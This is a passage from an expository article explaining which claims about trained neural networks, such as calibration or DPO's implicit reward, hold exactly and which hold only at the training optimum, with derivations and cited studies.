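# How optimum-only equivalence theorems shape beliefs about trained models

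## What an optimum-only equivalence theorem says

Machine-learning researchers often prove that a neural network built for one job would also be something else if its training went perfectly, such as a forecaster of true probabilities, a reward function, or a model of the data it learned from. Such a result is an equivalence theorem. Real training never goes perfectly, so it matters which parts of the claim depend on perfect training. An *optimum-only equivalence* is a proven match between a network and another object that holds only if training reaches the global optimum, the lowest error score any model could get. An *exact identity* is a match that holds by definition or by algebra, whatever numbers the network contains, even before training. Many well-known papers contain both.

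### How a network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers describing an input and produces numbers describing a prediction. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, introduce the subject to physicists with the example of a particle detector. The input is the list of energies recorded by the sensors, and the network has to predict whether an electron or a proton left them. A simulator supplies examples with known answers. A language model is also a neural network. Its input is text, and the known answer is the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next.

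Training needs a loss, a number that scores each prediction against the right answer, lower being better. Gradient descent then works out how the average loss over the examples would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \lambda \,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. Nothing in the procedure announces that it has finished. Engineers stop when the budget runs out, or when the loss on examples they kept aside stops falling.

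The training loss is the average loss over the finite set of training examples. The population loss is the average over the true distribution, meaning everything the world (or the simulator) could produce, weighted by how often each case occurs. The theorems concern only the population loss, which nobody can compute exactly because we have only samples from the true distribution. A model's excess loss is the difference between its population loss and the lowest possible population loss.

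A network that chooses among several answers produces one raw number, a logit, for each. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists as a standard choice for classification. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Measured in nats, the loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

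### The simplest case

Suppose an event happens with probability 0.7 and a model predicts it with probability $q$. Seven times in ten the model pays $-\ln q$, and three times in ten it pays $-\ln(1-q)$, so its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.7$. The curve bends upward throughout, so 0.7 is the only minimum.

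| Prediction $q$ | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

(The minimum is 0.611 and not zero because the event really is uncertain, and no forecaster can do anything about that.) The last column has a name of its own. It is the KL divergence from the true distribution $p$ to the predicted one $q$, a measure of how far apart they are:

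$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

A classifier faces many such cases, since each input $x$ has its own true probabilities. The population loss is an average over inputs, so if the model's output at each input can be set independently of the others, the loss is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities at every input. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. Squared error is another example.

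So "a classifier outputs true probabilities" is a theorem with a short proof, but it is only about the minimizer of the loss. The proof doesn't involve gradient descent or neural networks. The same training procedure and loss may produce a model that predicts 0.6 for the event above, and the theorem only establishes which prediction would have been better.

### What has to be true

The proof assumed that the model can set its output at each input independently of all the others, which amounts to unlimited capacity. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) states this condition explicitly as a "weak realizability" assumption that the true probabilities are among the functions the model can express. Very large networks come close to meeting it in principle, because many architectures can approximate any function in the limit of infinite size. Duarte and colleagues caution that a finite network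 may not be able to.

Minimizing a strictly proper loss recovers the true probabilities only if the model can represent them. The developers of scikit-learn, a popular software library, told users in its guide that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes log loss. (Predictions are calibrated if, among all the cases that get a probability of 0.7, the event happens 70 percent of the time.) *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice and gives a counterexample. Half the data come from class 0, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half from class 1, spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, and the best such curve reaches about 0.8 just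 to the left of 1, where the true probability is 0.5. This error remains even though log loss is strictly proper and the curve minimizes it on the true distribution.

The second condition is that the loss is averaged over the true distribution, and that this distribution covers every input one cares about. With a finite training set, a network big enough to satisfy the capacity condition is also big enough to memorize the data. If each input occurs once in the training set, the network minimizes training loss by giving probability 1 to whichever label appeared, even if that label's true probability is 0.7, so perfect optimization of the training loss leads away from the equivalence. The loss also doesn't constrain the output on inputs that have zero probability under the distribution, so two optimal models can disagree completely on them.

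A milder failure of coverage is more common. Duarte and colleagues point out that physicists often train on equal numbers of signal and background events, while in the real detector signal may be very rare or absent. Take a classifier that is perfect on the balanced data and outputs 0.9 for some event. If only one real event in a thousand is signal, Bayes' theorem puts the actual probability for that event below 1 percent. (With known frequencies one can correct for this. Often they are not known.)

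Training must also reach the global minimum, which is the condition most clearly unmet in practice. Błasiok and colleagues note that gradient-descent algorithms can only be expected to find approximate local minima, where small changes no longer reduce the loss much. With early stopping, practitioners deliberately end training before the training loss reaches its minimum, to avoid memorization.

Finally, many theorems assume something about how the data arise, and the important case for language models is human preference. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries, and developers use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models behave as people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences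 between responses and fit a reward model to them. Last, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The score is called the reward, and the language model is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to responses. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the model it started from, so that training does not change the policy too much.

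Fitting the reward model requires an assumption, most often the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 percent to 30, no three rewards can reproduce their preferences. No theorem can guarantee recovering "the true reward" from these preferences, because it does not exist, and more data or better optimization would not help.

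### Identities, and the titles built on them

The claim that a classifier outputs probabilities is an exact identity, because softmax produces positive numbers that add up to one, even in an untrained network with random weights. The claim that these are the true probabilities is an optimum-only equivalence, which holds only if every condition above is met. The word "true" marks the difference between the two claims, and it is easy to leave out of a title.

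Several paper titles make this mistake easy. They include *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019); *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, by Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020); *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023); and *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, by Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025). The best known is probably *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), whose subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

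Each of these papers gives an identity that defines the second object for any weights. This is enough to make the title true, but it does not show that the object is any good. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues define an implicit reward for any policy and reference model, but the equation that relates this reward to people's actual preferences is about the optimal policy. Readers naturally expect something called a "reward model" to work, so they come away with the stronger claim that it does.

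Papers usually state their results more carefully in the mathematics than in the title. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model is always the optimal Q-function (a function giving the total future reward to expect from each next step) "for some reward function". The words "for some" make this an identity, so even a network with random weights is optimal for some reward, presumably a useless one. In the same passage, they ask how to fine-tune the model so that this reward agrees with human preferences, and that agreement does require training.

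An exact identity can be true but uninformative, and Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, checked whether theirs was. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes the ones scoring above the group's average more likely. It appears to give every token in a response the same credit. Sullivan and Koller prove that its loss equals another loss in which separate steps of a response earn separate rewards. A step is a stretch that several responses in the group share, and its reward is the average score of those responses. The proof assumes two common settings of the algorithm, but the equality holds for any policy, however well trained. If no two responses ever began alike, however, the step rewards would reduce to the ordinary score for the whole response, and the theorem would be correct but uninteresting.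 So they trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, measured how much the responses overlapped, and found that shared openings were frequent.

### Probes

Such a measurement is a probe, which tests whether a trained model has a property that the claimed equivalence predicts. For "outputs true probabilities", the standard probe is calibration, since true probabilities are always calibrated. The results have changed over time, although the theorem about log loss was true throughout. According to Błasiok and colleagues, small early networks were well calibrated, the larger image classifiers of the mid-2010s were badly calibrated, and more recent image and language models are well calibrated again. They suggest that the gap between training loss and population loss explains the difference. The badly calibrated classifiers had fitted small data sets completely, whereas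 models trained on enormous data sets have a training loss close to their population loss.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran the probe on language models in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which have only had their initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many models trained further to follow instructions were not, and were typically overconfident. In one family, a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but after further training with DPO, whose loss is not strictly proper for this purpose, it was badly calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by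 step before answering mathematics questions were underconfident.

Failing the probe refutes the equivalence for that model, but passing it is only limited evidence, because being calibrated is a much weaker condition than matching the true probabilities. In the staircase example, a model that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about $x$. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of their good results requires only that no easily learned adjustment to the model's confidence would lower its loss further, not that the model has reached a global optimum. A model can meet that condition while still being far from the true probabilities.

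## What a nearly optimal model is guaranteed to share with the optimum

Trained models are near an optimum at best. A theorem about the optimum is still useful for such a model if the property it describes weakens slowly as the loss rises above its minimum. Some properties do weaken slowly, but others can disappear at an excess loss too small to notice. With log loss, we can work out which properties persist, because the excess loss measures how far the model is from the true distribution.

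### Excess loss is a KL divergence

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of answer $y$ given input $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ for the model's. The model's population loss is the average of $-\ln q(y\mid x)$. The truth itself has the lowest possible loss, the average of $-\ln p(y\mid x)$. Subtracting gives

$$L(q)-L(p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

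so the excess loss is the KL divergence from the truth to the model, as it was for the single event with probability 0.7, but now averaged over inputs. This is an exact identity, so it applies to the models people actually have.

The guarantee also extends to whole documents. A language model's probability for a document is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the log-probabilities add up. If one model's loss per token is lower than another's, then its KL divergence from the true distribution over documents of $n$ tokens is lower by $n$ times the difference. Cao and Vempala (2025) use this result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

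Nobody can compute the excess for real text, though. As Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out, it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. Developers measure the loss, which is the excess plus whatever uncertainty text has anyway. (The exception is data generated by another model, whose probabilities are then the truth. Two of the experiments below rely on this.)

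### Pinsker's inequality, and what happens over a thousand tokens

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Suppose a language model has an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token. Its total variation distance from the true next-token distribution, averaged over contexts from the training distribution, is then at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. The bound holds after averaging because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. So for any yes-or-no question about the next token, such as whether it will be a digit, the model's probability is off by no more than 0.1 on average. Not every training method gives a guarantee like this. A generative adversarial network, which is trained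 to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real data, can come close to its training optimum and still miss much of the data distribution.

Over 1,000 tokens the same excess adds up to 20 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of about 3.2. Total variation can't exceed 1 in any case, so the bound is empty. (The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does better for large divergences, but at 20 nats it keeps the distance below 1 by only about one part in a billion.)

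The distance over the whole sequence can really be close to 1, so this is not a flaw in the inequality. The forecaster who says 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 has an excess loss of 0.022 nats and a total variation distance of exactly 0.1, almost the case just described. Over 1,000 independent events, the truth produces about 700 occurrences and the forecaster's model about 600, each give or take 15, so counting the occurrences is almost always enough to tell the two apart.

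Some guarantee remains for shorter stretches of text. Cao and Vempala apply Pinsker's inequality to a window of $k$ tokens that the model writes after real text. At 0.02 nats per token, a test that looks only at the text so far and the window can separate the model from the truth by at most 0.32 when $k$ is 10. The bound reaches 1 at $k=100$, where it no longer rules anything out.

Trained models drift over long outputs. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generates. The two are equal for a perfect model. They tested four families of base models, up to about 70 billion parameters, on encyclopedia passages, stories and programming solutions. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly along the passage, while the entropy of the models' own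 text kept rising.

Scaling up helped very little with prose and moderately with code. For the two text datasets, the fitted trend was so shallow that reducing the discrepancy tenfold would take roughly ten billion times as much data. Developers usually counter the drift by suppressing low-probability tokens during generation, which makes the log loss worse, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning has a similar effect. A chatbot's long, coherent answers are therefore poor evidence that it is close to the distribution of its training text.

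### Rare responses

Pinsker's inequality controls differences between probabilities, but many interpretations of a model depend on ratios, which KL divergence barely controls. Suppose a response has true probability $10^{-6}$ and the model gives it $10^{-8}$. The model's log-probability for the response is too low by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, but the divergence rises by only about 3.6 millionths of a nat. The response itself adds $10^{-6}\times\ln 100$, or about 4.6 millionths, and about 1 millionth is offset because the missing probability goes to other responses and slightly lowers the loss on them. An excess loss of 0.02 nats could include more than five thousand such errors.

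The opposite error, giving the same response a probability of $10^{-4}$, which is a hundred times too high, adds more to the KL divergence, but still only about 94 millionths of a nat. The implicit reward in DPO is a constant times a log-ratio, so a small KL divergence barely limits how wrong that reward can be for a rare response.

Such errors can't be common, at least among responses drawn from the true distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that if the divergence is $D$, the share of these responses to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low is at most $D/(\ln N-1)$. For $D=0.02$ and $N=100$, this is 0.6 percent. The one-in-a-million response above meets the bound almost exactly, so the bound can't be tightened much. For a long response with $D=20$, the bound rules nothing out until $N$ passes a billion, because it exceeds 100 percent.

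Training may do better than this worst case. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the share of badly underrated samples did not grow. They also saw that share rise during training while the divergence was still falling. In both cases, the loss was a poor guide to the share of badly underrated samples.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured the errors on individual sequences. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and treated its output as an artificial language whose true probabilities they could compute. Then they trained new models on a million sequences from it and scored 500,000 fresh ones. On average, the new models gave these sequences too little probability. Any imperfect model must do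 this, because the average error in log-probability over true samples is minus the KL divergence. More informatively, the error grew as sequences became rarer. The models also gave too much probability to ill-formed sequences made by altering real ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

### What the loss leaves free

A model can have a low average excess loss and still be far from the optimum on some inputs. For example, an excess of 0.02 nats is compatible with a model that is perfect in 999 contexts out of a thousand and 20 nats off in the remaining one. The rarer a context is, the less it affects the average. Inputs outside the training distribution don't affect it at all, so even optimal models can disagree on them.

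Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a tiny language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No sentence in it can begin with "abaa", but an ordinarily trained model still balanced the letters 43.7 percent of the time when it continued prompts like that. They then trained two more models with extra examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates, so the loss could not have determined the behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive biases, meaning that the network and its training favour some solutions over other equally good ones.

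Reizinger and colleagues also have a result for prompts that are merely very rare. They start with a data distribution for which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, provably arises. They then construct another distribution, arbitrarily close to the first in KL divergence, that lacks this ability on long enough prompts.

The loss also leaves some quantities undetermined on perfectly ordinary inputs. Adding the same number $c(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged:

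$$\frac{e^{z_i+c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c(x)}}=\frac{e^{c(x)}e^{z_i}}{e^{c(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same function of the input, $c(x)$, to every logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100. At the optimum, the difference between two logits must equal the log-ratio of the true probabilities, but their overall level can be anything. More data and better optimization don't determine the level, because models that differ only in level have exactly the same loss. Any other interpretation of the classifier that depends on the level needs support from something other than the classification loss.

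A model's internal representations, the lists of numbers from which it computes its logits, are determined at the optimum but not near it. Under a mild condition, two models with exactly the same output probabilities have the same representations up to an invertible linear map, by a known theorem that covers language models and many classifiers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map can match their representations. To construct such pairs, they take very confident models and rearrange the directions that represent the different answers, which hardly affects the loss when the unlikely answers have almost no probability. They found a similar effect in trained classifiers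 of small photographs, some of which performed equally well with quite different representations.

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, work out how small the divergence would have to be. If neither model ever gives any answer a probability below $\tau$ (and $\tau<1/3$), then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

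where $z$ and $z'$ are the two models' logits, shifted so that each set averages zero. With $\tau$ at one in a million, the divergence must be about a billionth of a nat before the right-hand side falls to 1. They then trained student networks to imitate a teacher network. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence lost concepts that a simple linear classifier could read off the teacher's representations. Students that matched its logits kept them much better.

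### Calibration without a global optimum

The guarantee of calibration is much more robust, because it doesn't require the model to be near the global optimum. Suppose an event happens only 60 percent of the time when a model predicts 0.7. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would then reduce the average loss on those cases by 0.023 nats. If no such replacement can reduce a model's loss, the model must be calibrated.

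The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues turns this into a quantitative statement that also covers small errors. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability and $y$ the outcome, 0 or 1. The allowed adjustments replace $f(x)$ with $f(x)+\eta(f(x))$, where the result stays between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can reduce the expected squared error. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$ over 1-Lipschitz functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1, and it is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. For every predictor and every distribution,

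$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\le\text{post-processing gap}\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

The left half has a short proof. Take any $\eta$ and let $\beta$ be the value of that expectation. Moving each prediction by $\beta\,\eta(f(x))$ changes the expected squared error by $-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, a reduction of at least $\beta^2$. (If a prediction leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only helps.)

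For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues instead adjust the logit, by at most 4 in either direction, and use a version of smCE whose test functions are ¼-Lipschitz in the logit. They show that this version satisfies $2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2\le\text{gap}\le 4\,\mathrm{smCE}$. The ordinary smCE is never larger, so the lower bound applies to it too. For example, if no allowed adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the ordinary smCE is at most 0.01, however far the model's loss is above the minimum.

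The condition concerns population loss, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee it. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that deep networks should come close to meeting it, since a few more layers can carry out a simple adjustment to the predictions, and good training would already have made any such adjustment that lowers the loss. Logistic regression can't do this, because its logit must be a linear function of the inputs and an adjusted logit usually isn't one. Błasiok and colleagues prove the condition for an idealized procedure that minimizes squared error plus a complexity penalty, and *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the approach to training on a finite sample with a standard penalty.

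Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theorem to language models, proving that a model's confidence in the most likely meaning of its answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence can lower the loss. To make such an adjustment, the model must predict how likely each meaning is before it produces its first token. They tested whether this matters by training small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics problems, the models whose answers were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones. This fits their finding that step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration, since a model that reasons its way to an answer usually can't predict it beforehand.

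Similar arguments can guarantee more than calibration. Cao and Vempala show that if a test can distinguish a model's $k$-token windows from real ones with advantage $\epsilon$, then reweighting the model with that test lowers its loss by at least $\epsilon^2/4k$ per token. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $k=100$, this minimum reduction is 0.000025 nats. So if a slightly larger network achieves no such reduction, no test of limited size can distinguish the smaller network's output from the training distribution with advantage $\epsilon$. The theorem does not directly apply to real training, because it covers recurrent networks, an older design than those in current language models, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss at each network size. Its bound on running time also grows faster than exponentially with $k$.

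A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee good decisions. A model that predicts 0.49 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.51 whenever it isn't has a smooth calibration error of only about 0.005, because no gentle adjustment can move the two predictions far apart. But someone who acts whenever the prediction exceeds one half is wrong every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen at any level of smooth calibration error above zero. The paper's remedy is to add a little random noise to the predictions before using them. This restores a guarantee for every bounded proper loss, but only relative to competing predictions that also have noise added.

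Calibration can even force a model to state falsehoods that the optimum would not. If the training text contained no errors, the exact optimum would give falsehoods probability zero and so never state one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model trained on a finite sample can't match this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. They expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once.

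## How a language model comes to be called a reward model

DPO uses the same log loss as ordinary language-model training, but applies it to predicting which of two responses a person prefers. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is based on a short derivation that turns this prediction task into a way to train the language model itself. Every step of the derivation is an exact identity except one, and the claim that the resulting reward reflects people's preferences depends on that step.

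### From preferences to a loss

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ gives 75 percent. The percentage depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

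In RLHF, developers fit $r$ to preference data and then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning only approximates the best policy, but algebra gives it exactly. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

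$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the only optimum. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Any other policy falls short by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_r$.)

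Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

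$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Everything up to this point is exact, for any reward function and the policy that is optimal for it. In the final step, Rafailov and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a trainable one, $\pi_\theta$. This gives every response an implicit reward,

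$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and they fit the policy to pairs in which a person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces a separate network's score. Each gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ up and that of the other response $y_l$ down. The size of the push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for $y_l$ and close to 0 when it is much higher for $y_w$.

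### What is true of any policy

Every policy $\pi_\theta$ is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward $\hat r$. Substituting $\hat r$ into the formula for the optimum multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which gives back $\pi_\theta$. Since $\pi_\theta$ already sums to one, normalizing doesn't change it.

Training starts from the reference model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the implicit reward is then zero for every response. The reference model is the best policy for a reward of zero, since any change would incur the penalty without increasing the reward. The initial loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats per pair, the same as for guessing by coin flip.

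The implicit reward $\hat r$, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not the policy improves. The average is also high for a model that has drifted into nonsense, so these scores are not evidence of quality.

Rafailov and colleagues prove a more substantial result, that every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, provided the policy can be any distribution. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, but training may not find it.

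The shift limits what the implicit reward can mean even after perfect training. Suppose all the responses to one prompt were worth five points more than before. People's choices between them would be the same, and so would the optimal policy and its implicit reward. It therefore can't determine whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. (An explicit reward model has the same limitation if its training data only compare responses to the same prompt.)

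### What requires the optimum

The DPO loss is a two-way log loss whose predicted probability is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))$. Log loss is strictly proper, so the population loss is lowest when this prediction equals the true preference rate for every pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in log-odds, the best possible predictor outputs $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that people prefer the first response. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this number is the true reward gap. The subtitle rests on the optimum-only equivalence that follows: if the comparisons cover the responses, a policy that reaches the minimum has an implicit reward equal to the true one, up to the shift.

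In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever some reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry loss of any reward function equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, and every policy is optimal for some reward function. A reward function therefore minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss exactly when its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss.

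For the circular 70-to-30 preferences described earlier, the best-fitting rewards are all equal if the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair. RLHF and DPO then both leave a uniform reference model unchanged, predict 50 percent for each pair, and have an excess loss of 0.082 nats. The two methods match exactly, but the reward they share doesn't describe anyone's preferences, so evidence that DPO matches RLHF is not evidence that the implicit reward is good.

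Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when they don't form a cycle. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, the model requires the log-odds to add, so 84 percent must prefer A to C. If only 75 percent do, no rewards fit all three rates. Wills and colleagues measure such violations by adding the log-odds around triangles of responses. The sum is zero on every triangle exactly when a reward function exists that fits the preferences. They prove that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to this mismatch.

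For a policy near the optimum, Wills and colleagues also relate the loss to how often the implicit reward picks the response that people prefer. If the excess loss is $\varepsilon$ nats, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, for example, the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. An excess loss of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. This can happen where people split 60 to 40 and a model gives the more popular response just under a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The model's excess loss is then about 0.02 nats, and it agrees with 40 percent of choices instead of 60.

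An early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues also indicates how far real training can be from the shared optimum. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO reached a higher reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. They present this as evidence that DPO optimizes better, which seems right. It also means that at least one of the methods was some way from the optimum, since two methods that both reached it would not differ like this.

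### A response that people prefer and the optimal policy avoids

The formula for the optimum has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B. Dividing the optimal policy's probability for A by its probability for B gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

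The optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the preference between A and B and the penalty weight $\beta$. If 75 percent of people prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $3^{10}=59{,}049$. But if the reference model gave A only a millionth of B's probability, the optimal odds are about 0.059, so the optimal policy still produces B about 17 times as often as A.

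| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Optimal odds of A against B |
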